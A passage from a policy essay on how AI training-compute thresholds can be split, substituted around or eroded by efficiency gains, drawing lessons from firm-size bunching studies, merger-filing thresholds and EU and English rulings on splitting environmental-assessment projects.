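Since the thresholds ignore inference, a developer can train a smaller model and use more computation on each request. The model might generate many answers and keep the best, or reason longer before replying. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. The gains then level off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal computation reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These estimates come mainly from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson. They fit more recent data on coding, in which 1,000 times the inference computation was worth slightly more than a hundredfold increase in training computation. *Beyond Training* likewise supposes, as an illustration rather than a new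 measurement, that a model trained with 10^24 operations could substitute for one trained with 10^26.

The developer pays for the saving every time someone uses the model. When developers balance model size and data in the usual way, computation per token grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations needs about 10^11 per token, and one trained with 10^26 needs about 10^12. If the smaller model uses 1,000 times its normal amount, each token of the final answer takes 10^14. The developer has saved 9.9×10^25 operations in training and spends an extra 9.9×10^13 on each token, so the saving is gone after

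(9.9×10^25) / (9.9×10^13) = 10^12 tokens.

That is a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. The developer of a popular chatbot would soon pass that point and would have done better to train the larger model, but someone with a few hundred difficult questions would never reach it. Inference is therefore a poor substitute for training in a mass-market product, but it works well for narrow, demanding tasks such as searching for flaws in software, where a handful of answers could do serious harm.

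Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the excess inference computation into its training equivalent and add it to the total. But users choose how much computation to spend on a request, often after release and sometimes on their own hardware, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. In mathematics and coding, the rule would also cover models trained with 10^22 or 10^23 operations, and hundreds of models already exceed 10^23.

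Tools can improve a model without more training. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which gives a Claude model access to outside tools and databases.

### Reinforcement learning and the value of an operation

Even a complete count of training compute gives every operation equal weight. In 2025, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team argued that training operations are no longer equally valuable. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so how a law weighted the rest mattered little. Developers have since come to rely on reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems step by step.

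Epoch's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had further reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch thought the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores. But Epoch was guessing at both the compute and whether o1 was built from GPT-4o. Some of the improvement also comes from inference, because o1 reasons for longer on each question. Epoch's other example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, has a known starting point. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

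If Epoch's estimate for o1 is right, the 15% rule for further training fails where it matters most, because it would not have covered training that nearly doubled a test score.

Anthropic's data also show that capability does not depend on pre-training alone. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The index results came from different test settings, so a gap of three points means little, but a gap of twelve is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a matching change across the industry, with the best score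 on Epoch's own index growing almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. The timing roughly fits the rise of reasoning models, but does not prove that they caused the change.

The advantage may shrink as developers spend more compute on reasoning training. When it wrote about o1, Epoch AI estimated that this compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a reasoning stage that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would soon equal it, and both the EU and California would count it. A developer below the threshold would keep a large advantage only if reinforcement learning stayed as productive at that scale, which Epoch considered possible. Some of the work would still go uncounted. OpenAI's researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to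 reward models, which the European Commission leaves out of its count.

### Capable models below 10^26

A developer can use these methods without intending to avoid the law. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to pace their progress, and Kaplan disclosed in reply that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's post as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less", and adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. These models are therefore below the threshold even when all of their own training is counted.

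There is little reason to suspect that Anthropic was deliberately avoiding the 10^26 threshold. In June it had proposed a federal threshold of 10^25, which would be harder for it to avoid. A developer trying to get as much capability as possible without crossing 10^26 would also stop just short of that figure, not "considerably" below it. Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training.

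The threshold may still catch the most powerful models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. That is a guess, and such guesses can be unreliable. Nesov previously estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 operations, but he says in the same reply that he now thinks several of them took less than 10^26.

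### How long a fixed threshold keeps its meaning

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If so, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take, after t years,

10^26 / 6^t.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls from 10^26 operations to 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two. It halves in less than five months and falls tenfold in about 15. The developer in Case E, who uses 5×10^25 operations, may therefore be only about five months ahead of the methods on which the threshold was based. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the compute needed would take about eight months to halve and about 25 months to fall tenfold.

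The estimate becomes less reliable the further it is extended. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each token is 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Gains measured in the largest runs would then overstate how quickly developers with much less compute gain a capability. There is also evidence that progress has sped up. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Measured capability has not accelerated to match, and researchers disagree about why.

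By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, which includes the compute threshold, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by more than 80% between reports, and the legislature would still have to act to change the definition.

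The department will also have to decide what the threshold is for. If the aim is to cover every model capable of a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, even though this brings in smaller developers. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should follow the compute those models use, which could mean raising it.

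### Splitting, substitution and drift

A developer's total can fall below a threshold because the law counts its parts separately (splitting), because the developer has moved work to operations the law does not count (substitution), or because the same capability now takes less computation (drift). These problems need different remedies.

| Problem | Test cases | What happens to the computation | Remedy |
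|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A, B and D | The total is unchanged, but no single part exceeds the threshold | An aggregation rule |
| Substitution | C | A teacher, or later inference, supplies capability that the count misses | Count the missing work, or link a student's duties to its teacher |
| Drift | E | The total really falls | Update the threshold, or allow regulation below it |

Pistillo and Villalobos treat all four of their methods as loopholes, but the methods do not all raise the same problem. If a rule does not count further training, developers can split training to stay under the threshold. Distillation and heavier inference are forms of substitution. Expansion is an efficiency gain, so it belongs with drift.

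Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover Case E, which no aggregation rule can reach. Without such a rule, though, it would not solve Case A for long, because the developer could divide the same 1.2×10^26 operations into thirteen runs instead of three at almost no extra cost. A rule against deliberate avoidance could reach a developer that split its training or built a teacher model to escape the law, but not one that found a better way to train.

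## What firms have been measured doing just below size thresholds

Economists have tested how firms respond to size thresholds by counting firms and transactions on either side of them. An unusual concentration just below a threshold, called bunching, suggests that some firms are there because of the law. The right remedy depends on how they got there, which is harder to find out.

### How economists estimate bunching

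Without a rule, sizes usually follow a smooth curve. There are slightly fewer firms with 50 workers than with 49, just as there are slightly fewer with 49 than with 48. An economist fits a curve to sizes that the rule is unlikely to affect, extends it across the threshold, and compares its predictions with the actual counts. In an LSE blog post on French firms, for example, the researchers drew a fourth-order polynomial through the undistorted points alone. If n is the number of firms observed in a size band and c is the number the curve predicts, then

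excess = sum of (n − c) over the bands just below the line

shortfall = sum of (c − n) over the bands just above it.

Suppose factories need a permit once they emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. The figures are invented.

| Tonnes per year | Plants predicted | Plants observed |
|---|---|---|
| 80–90 | 120 | 120 |
| 90–100 | 110 | 154 |
| 100–110 | 100 | 66 |
| 110–120 | 90 | 80 |
| 120–130 | 80 | 80 |

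Just under 100 tonnes, there are 44 more plants than predicted, an excess of 40%. Between 100 and 120 tonnes, there are 44 fewer than predicted (34 + 10). The simplest explanation is that 44 plants that would have been in the higher range cut their emissions to just under 100 tonnes, or only reported that they had.

Splitting a plant leaves a different pattern. If an owner replaces one 190-tonne plant with two 95-tonne plants, two plants appear just below the threshold and one disappears from far above it. The excess below the threshold is then larger than the shortfall above it, and an economist who looks only near the threshold won't find the missing plant.

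| What the firm does | Trace in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Independent records of size all show the spike | Duties that increase in smaller steps |
| Delays growth | Firms stay just below the line longer than at other sizes | More time to comply after crossing |
| Divides | Extra small units, with larger ones missing from well above the line | An aggregation rule |
| Misreports | Declared sizes show the spike, but a second record does not | Checks against the second record |

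### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimates on manufacturing firms in 2000. The number of firms with n workers falls roughly in proportion to n^−1.8, but there are more firms with 46 to 49 workers than this pattern predicts, and fewer with 50 to 58. From about 59 workers, the same pattern resumes at a lower level.

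The lower level matters most for their estimate, because a one-off cost of crossing would produce a spike and a gap but would not keep larger firms smaller than they would otherwise be. In their model the curve above the gap is multiplied by

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)).

Here τ is the cost of labour with the regulation divided by its cost without it, β is the 1.8 in the power law, and θ measures how fast output grows as a manager adds workers. With θ at 0.8, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the regulation works like a 2.3% tax on wages. This gives T = 1.023^−4, or about 0.91, which means there are about 9% fewer firms of each size above the gap than the curve from below would predict. With θ at 0.5, the same drop implies a tax of 5.9%, so the estimated cost depends heavily on the assumed value of θ. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages are partly rigid and 1.3% if they are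 fully flexible.

They also found signs that firms delayed growing to 50 workers. From one year to the next, 12% of firms with 49 workers stayed at exactly that size, compared with 4% of firms with 47 workers and 2% of firms with 52. Splitting seems to explain less of the break at 50. Firms that belong to no larger group show the same break, so corporate groups splitting into subsidiaries cannot fully explain it. The break became less pronounced when the researchers added subsidiaries together, which suggests that some groups had split. But a company that splits has to file separate accounts, show that its parts operate autonomously and give up some control.

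All of this relies on the number of workers each employer declared on its tax return. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce*, rebuilt the same measure from social security records, which list every job and expose employers to heavy fines for errors. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Under-declaring by one worker became more common at exactly 50 employees, under-declaring by two at 51, and so on, so the declared total came to 49 more often than honest mistakes would explain.

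The false figure was useful because it was public and almost nobody checked it, though it had no effect on the firm's tax bill. The labour laws used a different measure, based on full-time equivalents. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains that neither workers nor outside unions had the contract details needed to calculate it. A union looking for firms that should have a works council therefore had to rely on the declared size. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared size passed 49.

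Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting explained much, because employers who lied risked fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. They also found that investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as one would expect if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But a firm that has 51 workers and declares 49 will seem to invest 4% more per worker than it does, because investment is divided by the declared headcount. The same distortion could explain their finding that firms just below the threshold are unusually productive.

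The payroll evidence is the stronger of the two on the spike itself, but it does not fully settle what the regulation costs, because Garicano and colleagues relied mainly on the lower curve above the threshold and reported similar estimates from payroll data. Askenazy and colleagues followed firms over time and concluded that the threshold may have only limited effects on growth. To the extent that firms misreported their size, adding subsidiaries together or lowering the threshold to 40 would have achieved little. Inspectors needed to compare the tax returns with the payroll records the state already held.

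### Mergers priced just below the filing threshold

In the United States, firms must notify the antitrust agencies before completing a merger above a certain value. The threshold was $50 million in 2001 and has risen with national income since 2005. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) summarises a study of deals by US firms from 2001 to 2019. There were about 40% more deals than expected just below the thresholds that trigger a review, according to the study's abstract.

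Their checks make an innocent explanation unlikely. The cluster moved each year when the government adjusted the threshold. It did not appear just below the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which never require notification. Two students at KU Leuven, Defoor and Denayer, later found the same clustering in nearly 10,000 deals from 2004 to 2023, according to Financial Forum. All-cash deals were more than twice as likely as others to fall just below the threshold.

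These buyers rarely needed to divide anything or choose a smaller company. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that deals just below the threshold more often included earn-outs, payments that depend on how the acquired business performs. Earn-outs give managers more discretion over the value they assign to the deal. Buyers also paid a lower premium but offered sellers other benefits, such as longer liability insurance for directors and a job for the chief executive. An earn-out can be an ordinary way to settle a disagreement about what a company is worth, but the combination suggests that some buyers moved part of the price into terms that the threshold captured poorly.

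This is substitution, in the terms used for training compute, so the remedy is a broader measure of value. The Federal Trade Commission reached a similar view when it examined a decade of unreported acquisitions by the five largest US technology firms. According to *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023), the agency found that many would have been reportable if the threshold had included debt, deferred pay and milestone payments.

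### Responses that leave no spike

A bunching test misses some of the largest responses to a threshold. When Congress raised the merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, some deals that had required notification no longer did. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared these deals with larger ones that still required it, and compared mergers within an industry with mergers across industries. A general merger boom would affect both size groups, so a rise confined to newly exempt deals between competitors suggests that the higher threshold caused it.

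Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) reports that notifications in the newly exempt range fell from an average of 1,732 a year to 5, and investigations from 160 to 12. Same-industry mergers rose by 324 a year relative to the comparison groups. The relative rise was still between 21% and 25% when Wollmann excluded either the very large mergers or the software industry.

This result could arise without anyone pricing a deal at $49.9 million, because firms went ahead with mergers that they would probably not have attempted if the agencies had been watching. People's preference for round numbers was also a practical reason not to look for a spike just below $50 million. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but no more than ten in any of the neighbouring $100,000 bands. He also expected the law's ban on manipulating deal values to discourage bunching, but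 Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found bunching using a different method.

In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objected that Wollmann's study could not show harm. Wollmann treated two firms as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, but such industries are often far broader than a real market. In 52 of 80 cartel cases that Stapp cites, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the market the cartel affected. Firms might also have merged simply because merging had become cheaper. These objections weaken the case that the extra mergers damaged competition, which Wollmann had said his data could not settle, but they do not cast doubt on the finding that firms responded to the threshold. Later research on kidney dialysis, where markets are local and easier to define, does find harm. According to Microeconomic Insights'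 *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt mergers there lowered the quality of care, and requiring notification of every merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

The exemption also led more firms to withhold merger prices. A company that must notify the agencies loses nothing by announcing the price, but an exempt company that does so might attract their attention. Wollmann found no published price for 59.7% of more than 123,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011. After 2001, deals without a published price rose by nearly 50% relative to those with one. He inferred some missing prices from annual accounts. If a company reports spending $40 million on acquisitions in a year when it made only one, that deal cost $40 million. Most of the inferred prices were between about $10 million and $100 million, so many of the deals without a published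 price would have needed a notification under the old threshold. He concluded that studies restricted to published prices had missed more than half of the affected business.

A threshold can also miss activity because of what it measures. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, point out that the merger rules also consider the book value of the acquired company's assets, and that accounting standards exclude most intangible assets, such as software developed in-house, from that value. They found that thousands of acquisitions went unreported as a result. A valuable software company may fall far below the threshold without anyone arranging it, because so few of its assets are on its books.

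Serial buying, in which one company acquires many small rivals, could account for part of the rise in exempt mergers. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* associates the 2001 change with a shift toward same-industry deals and repeat buyers, although the pattern differs between manufacturing and services. Serial buying resembles splitting because each purchase may be exempt while the total is large. But the buyer has not divided anything, since the acquired companies were already separate. An aggregation rule would have to add up purchases over time.

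### Why some thresholds produce little bunching

Bunching depends first on how much a firm saves by staying below the threshold. France also has a threshold at 10 employees, above which firms pay social security contributions monthly instead of quarterly and face a higher training tax. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the recurring cost of crossing it was close to zero in every sector they examined. The cost is larger at 50 employees. Crossing that threshold is worthwhile only for firms that would have at least about 59 workers, some 20% above it, so a firm that could profitably employ 200 people will not shrink to 49 to avoid a works council.

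By the same reasoning, an AI developer that needs 1.1×10^26 operations might trim its training to stay under a threshold of 10^26. One that needs 5×10^26 would lose too much by trimming, but it could still split the work into several runs if the law counted each run separately.

Changing size also takes time and money. In a version of the French model with hiring costs, a growing firm may spend a year or two with 50 to 58 workers, even though it would be better off at 49 at any one moment, because hiring everyone at once would be more expensive.

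Firms may also be unable to control their size precisely, and researchers may be unable to measure it precisely. The main French estimate allows for errors with a standard deviation of 0.12 on a logarithmic scale, or about 13%. Garicano and colleagues showed that at a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 65%, the spike just below the threshold is almost impossible to see. They suggest that measurement error, uneven enforcement and overlapping rules may explain why researchers in several other countries found little distortion around similar thresholds.

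### Whether training compute bunches below 10^25 or 10^26

The public evidence is too thin to show whether AI developers bunch just below compute thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) analysed Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had compute estimates for about 450 models released from 2010 to 2024. They reported about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 as of April 2025. The paper forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold and does not test for bunching. Such small counts would make that test difficult.

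The first problem is the number of models. At the end of 2023, the database had 15 models between 10^24 and 10^25. Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only one or two of them would fall between 8×10^24 and 10^25. Suppose there were now enough for the curve to predict five in that band. An excess of 40%, as large as the one for mergers, would add two. If models arrive independently, chance alone would produce seven or more about 24% of the time. For an excess of 40% to stand two standard deviations above the expected number N,

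0.4N ≥ 2√N, so N ≥ 25.

A researcher would therefore need an expected 25 models in a narrow band just below the threshold, and would have to estimate that number from a curve. Kumar and Manning doubted that any standard statistical distribution fits the historical data. The distribution of sizes also keeps shifting as developers train larger models.

Comparing the forecast with later counts would not solve the problem. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 77 models above 10^25, with a 90% interval from 51 to 119. If 20 developers had each trimmed one model to stay below the threshold, the count would fall from 77 to 57, still inside the interval. Kumar and Manning also noted that regulation might deter companies from releasing models above the threshold, which would lower the count without adding any models below it.

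Poor measurement would blur any real spike. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. Vladimir Nesov later concluded that his first estimate for several Claude Opus 4 models was at least three times too high. That error is much larger than the 65% that hides the French spike, and it put the models above 10^26 when his later estimate put them below. Estimates also tend to be round numbers, and rounding can create clusters, as it did at $50 million.

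The missing models may not be a random sample either. Epoch AI's database includes models that are widely cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or among the best of their time. Kumar and Manning warn that it becomes less complete further below the frontier. In 2023 a model just under 10^25 was close to the largest. The frontier has since moved well above that, so the database is now more likely to miss models just below the EU's threshold. If developers behave like merging companies, those just below a threshold may also have the strongest reason not to publish their figures.

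Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models does come from a developer that knows the true totals. Many of those models were too far below 10^26 to look bunched, but one company's general statement cannot rule out bunching elsewhere. Researchers could run a better test, modeled on the comparison with hotel deals, by looking for a spike at 10^25 among models offered in the EU and checking that none appears among models sold only in other countries. They would need accurate totals for many more models, and dividing the sample would leave fewer in each group.

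Even a good test would mainly detect developers that trim a model to just below the threshold. The developer in Case A instead splits 1.2×10^26 operations into three equal runs. A database of models would record the full total, above the 10^26 threshold, and a database of runs would record three entries at 4×10^25, far below it, so neither would show a spike just under the threshold.

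## When several projects count as one: environmental impact assessment

A developer that divides its work may leave no trace in the statistics, so regulators need a rule, set in advance, for deciding which parts belong together. Courts have worked one out for building projects. Before approving a large road, mine or housing estate, authorities in many countries require an environmental impact assessment, a study of the development's effects on its surroundings that is open to public comment. The duty applies to a "project", often only above a certain size, so whoever decides where one project ends and the next begins also decides whether an assessment is required.

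In the EU the duty comes from a directive adopted in 1985 and amended several times since. The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a digest of court rulings, describes the directive's two lists of projects. Those in Annex I, such as nuclear power stations, airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres and four-lane roads of at least 10 km, always need an assessment. For those in Annex II, which include urban development, each member state decides whether one is needed, either by examining individual cases or by setting its own thresholds, a step known as screening. The authorities may still approve a harmful project once they have considered the assessment's findings. A developer that avoids an assessment therefore mainly saves time and money and escapes public scrutiny. The same is largely true of avoiding AI laws that require developers to publish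 documents.

The directive defines a project as construction work, an installation or scheme, or some other intervention in the natural surroundings. That definition covers almost any building work but includes no test for telling one project from two, so judges have had to devise their own.

### Irish bogs and a Madrid ring road

Later judgments trace the rule against splitting to *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Irish law required an assessment for planting new forest on more than 70 hectares, and had thresholds of 100 hectares for reclaiming land and 50 for extracting peat. For forestry, the law also counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. A landowner who planted 60 hectares one year and an adjacent 60 the next would therefore need an assessment, but three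 neighbours who planted 60 hectares each would not.

A survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape in the west of Ireland, found 59 sites newly cleared for land reclamation. They covered 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. The clearances had destroyed limestone pavement and archaeological remains, and none had been assessed. Ireland objected that 256 hectares was a tiny part of an area of 30,000, and that the European Commission, which had brought the case, had not shown anyone misusing the thresholds. The Court found the second point irrelevant because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish law, so the Commission didn't have to wait for someone to exploit it. A country exceeds its discretion under the directive if it sets a threshold by size alone and does nothing to stop developers from evading the law by splitting projects.

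The Court was concerned that the combined work of the people clearing the Burren was likely to do significant damage. Nothing in the judgment suggests that they were acting together. Case D is similar in that two unconnected developers produce a large model for which neither is accountable.

Ireland lowered its thresholds for forestry and peat in 2001, according to the UN's food agency. Its authorities must now also carry out at least a preliminary examination of listed projects below the thresholds, a requirement that Ireland's Department of Housing describes as a safety net. But the European Commission later referred Ireland to the Court again over its assessment rules, and peat extraction was still among the problems.

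In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the Court of Justice considered Madrid's rebuilding of almost the whole of its ring road, the M-30, which the city had treated as 15 separate projects. Regional law required an assessment for work on more than 5 km of road. Only one of the 15 projects was that long, although the scheme as a whole far exceeded the threshold. The city said it had never intended to avoid the directive.

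The Court told the Spanish court to check whether the projects belonged together because of "their geographical proximity, their similarities and their interactions", and did not look into the city's motives. A regulator can establish these things from plans and maps, whereas the purpose tests in financial law require evidence of what someone intended. The Court also dismissed the argument that the scheme would be good for the environment, since the authorities would need an assessment to find that out. But the ruling came too late for Madrid because, as Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* reported, the road was almost complete.

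### Borders, test wells and seabed permits

A project can also fall below a threshold because a border runs through it. An Italian company wanted to build a high-voltage power line with about 41 km in Italy and 7.4 km in Austria. The directive requires an assessment for such lines above 15 km. The Austrian province of Carinthia counted only its own stretch and decided that it needed no assessment. In *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), the Court of Justice held that the whole line counted toward the threshold, and that Austria had to assess the part on its territory.

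Nobody had divided this line to escape the law, yet the Court relied on the same reasoning as in the Madrid case. A regulator would make the equivalent mistake with training compute if it counted only the operations performed in its own territory. A developer that ran 4×10^25 operations in each of three countries would then be below 10^26 in all of them.

*Marktgemeinde Straßwalchen and Others v Bundesminister für Wirtschaft, Familie und Jugend* (2015) concerned an Austrian company's permission to drill a test well to a depth of 4,150 metres and, if it found gas, to extract up to a million cubic metres to see whether the field was worth developing. The directive requires an assessment for commercial extraction above 500,000 cubic metres a day. The trial would have produced at most half that amount a day, but the authorities had not counted the about 30 other gas wells in the municipality.

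The Court of Justice held that the extraction threshold did not apply to exploratory drilling. The threshold covers large-scale production over some length of time, and a company cannot know how much gas a field will yield until it has drilled. But Annex II also lists "deep drilling", which includes test wells, so the authorities still had to screen the project. They had to consider it together with other projects of any kind, inside or outside the municipality.

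Experimental training runs raise a similar difficulty, and the European Commission's compute guidelines leave out those that fail. The Austrian case suggests a middle course, in which a regulator could exempt experiments from a threshold written for finished models but still require the developer to report them.

The case most favourable to splitting is *Regione Puglia* (2022). Italian law limits a permit for oil and gas exploration to 750 square kilometres. In August 2013 an Australian company, Global Petroleum, applied on a single day for four adjoining permits, each slightly under that limit. The region of Puglia argued that this was one project cut into four, covering about 3,000 square kilometres of seabed. The Court of Justice accepted a law that allowed one company to hold all four permits, subject to conditions. The combined area had to suit efficient exploration and not undermine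 fair competition for permits, and the authorities had to assess the combined effect on the environment.

The two conditions reflect two different laws. EU oil and gas law limits the area of each permit so that one company does not tie up seabed that several could explore more efficiently, but it does not limit how many permits a company may hold. As Stangl notes in *‘Salami Slicing’ of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, splitting a project to fit a size limit does not in itself break that law. The environmental directive is about harm, and the company's method of firing compressed air at the seabed might hurt marine life across all four areas. Italy also had a separate limit of 10,000 square kilometres on the total area of permits held by one operator and its corporate group. So whether parts should count together depends on what a limit is for. A compute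 threshold is meant to identify capable models, which is a reason to add up only the computation that contributes to the same capability.

### Vienna's threshold

An aggregation rule has little effect if the threshold is so high that even the combined project falls below it. In Vienna, the company WertInvest wanted to demolish the InterContinental Hotel and build a new complex in the historic centre, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Austrian law required an assessment only for urban projects with a site of at least 15 hectares and more than 150,000 square metres of floor space. The planned complex had a site of 1.55 hectares, about a tenth of the threshold, and 89,000 square metres of floor space, 59% of the threshold.

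The Court of Justice rejected this test. It explained in *The requirement to carry out an environmental impact assessment for an urban development project* (2023) that space in a city is limited, so thresholds this high exempt most urban projects in advance, and that a country using thresholds must also consider factors such as location. Agence Europe's *Austrian environmental assessment threshold is set too high* (2013) reports that ten years earlier the Court had faulted another Austrian threshold, which required an assessment for changes to airports only if they would add at least 20,000 flights a year.

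The Vienna ruling also forbids authorities to issue building permits for individual parts of a larger project before they have finished the assessment or decided that none is needed. This prevents a repeat of Madrid, where the builders had nearly finished by the time the judges ruled. Assessment before approval would matter even more for AI, because a developer cannot recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them.

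Austria's Federal Administrative Court has since ordered an assessment of the newest version of the project, and the investor has said he will appeal, according to Vindobona's *Heumarkt Project and UNESCO*. The city had approved that version without an assessment. The judges were mainly concerned with how the buildings would look from the Belvedere Garden and the City Park, as VOL.AT's *Next Round in Debate on Vienna Heumarkt Project* reports, and floor space is a poor guide to that.

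Compute thresholds are open to a similar objection, since Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. But while the Austrian legislature had to comply with a directive, no comparable higher law governs how low California's threshold must be, so only California's legislature can correct it.

### The English test for a single project

English courts apply rules derived from the same directive. Since a 1991 case, they have decided whether two developments are really one by asking if they are "integral parts of an inevitably more substantial development". Lawrence's *When two become one* sets out four factors that the High Court used in Wingfield, a 2019 case about up to 370 homes in Canterbury. Common ownership points to a single project, as does timing, for instance if the same committee decides both applications on the same day with reports that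 refer to each other. The third factor is functional interdependence, which means that one part cannot work without the other, as with a wind turbine and its grid connection. But a development that makes sense on its own merits, the fourth factor, is probably a separate project.

In Wingfield, the neighbouring site had received permission the year before, and the court found that the two projects were separate. It also held that whether projects are separate is a judgement for the planning authority, and that a court will overturn that judgement only if it is irrational or contains some other legal error. Lawrence calls such decisions "easy to explain but difficult to predict".

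The Court of Appeal had reached a similar result in Larkfleet, a 2015 case about a link road at Grantham and the housing planned beside it. The two were plainly connected, but the road was also worth building to relieve traffic in the town.

Tewkesbury Borough Council gave itself permission to build a bridge over a railway at Ashchurch in Gloucestershire. The bridge had no transport links and served no existing development, according to Landmark Chambers' *The “bridge to nowhere” appeal succeeds in the Court of Appeal*. It was meant to open up land for a new garden town of up to 10,195 homes, according to Local Government Lawyer. When the council applied for permission in 2020, no development plan yet included the town. The council screened the bridge by itself and concluded that it needed no environmental impact assessment, and the High Court agreed.

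The Court of Appeal quashed the permission in 2023. *Rex (Ashchurch Rural Parish Council) v Tewkesbury Borough Council* (The Public and Third Sector Law Reports, 2023) records that the council had counted the benefits of the future town in favour of the bridge while ignoring the harm the town might do. The council had also failed to ask properly whether the bridge was part of a larger project, which it had to do even without a firm plan for the houses.

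Findings like this are rare, according to the law firm Brodies. In a case from Llandaff in Cardiff, a court treated a waste-water pumping station and a large housing estate as separate projects because the station was also meant to serve other sites. Comparing this case with Ashchurch suggests that one-way dependence is not enough to make two developments a single project. A housing estate may be unable to function without a pumping station, but the station can still serve other sites, whereas the Ashchurch bridge was useless without the houses.

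### One project or cumulative effects

Treating two developments as one project is a different remedy from assessing their cumulative effects, though people often confuse them. Suppose the law requires an assessment for projects of more than 100 homes, and a builder applies to build 60 on one site and 70 on the next. If the two developments count as one project, the assessment must cover all 130 homes in full.

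If the two sites count as separate projects, both are below the threshold, and nobody will consider their combined effect unless the law lets the authority screen small projects too. If it does, the authority might find that 70 more homes would overload a road that already carries traffic from the first 60. It could then require an assessment of the second site. The first site would remain unassessed, and its traffic would be included in that assessment only as part of the background conditions.

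Cumulative assessment is therefore usually narrower, as Lawrence points out, and it can fail for lack of information. Brodies describes a challenge to two offshore wind farms whose substation might later be extended. The court accepted that too little was known about the extension to assess its effects, and let the approval stand. This gives developers some reason to keep later phases vague. But cumulative assessment also covers projects with different owners, as in the Burren, where treating them as a single project would be artificial.

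It also matters whether the harms add up. In another case that Brodies reports, a campaigner argued that the government should have combined the carbon emissions of three road schemes with those of other local schemes before comparing them with the national carbon budget. The court held that it was logical to compare each scheme with the budget individually. Carbon dioxide does not accumulate around a particular town as traffic or noise does.

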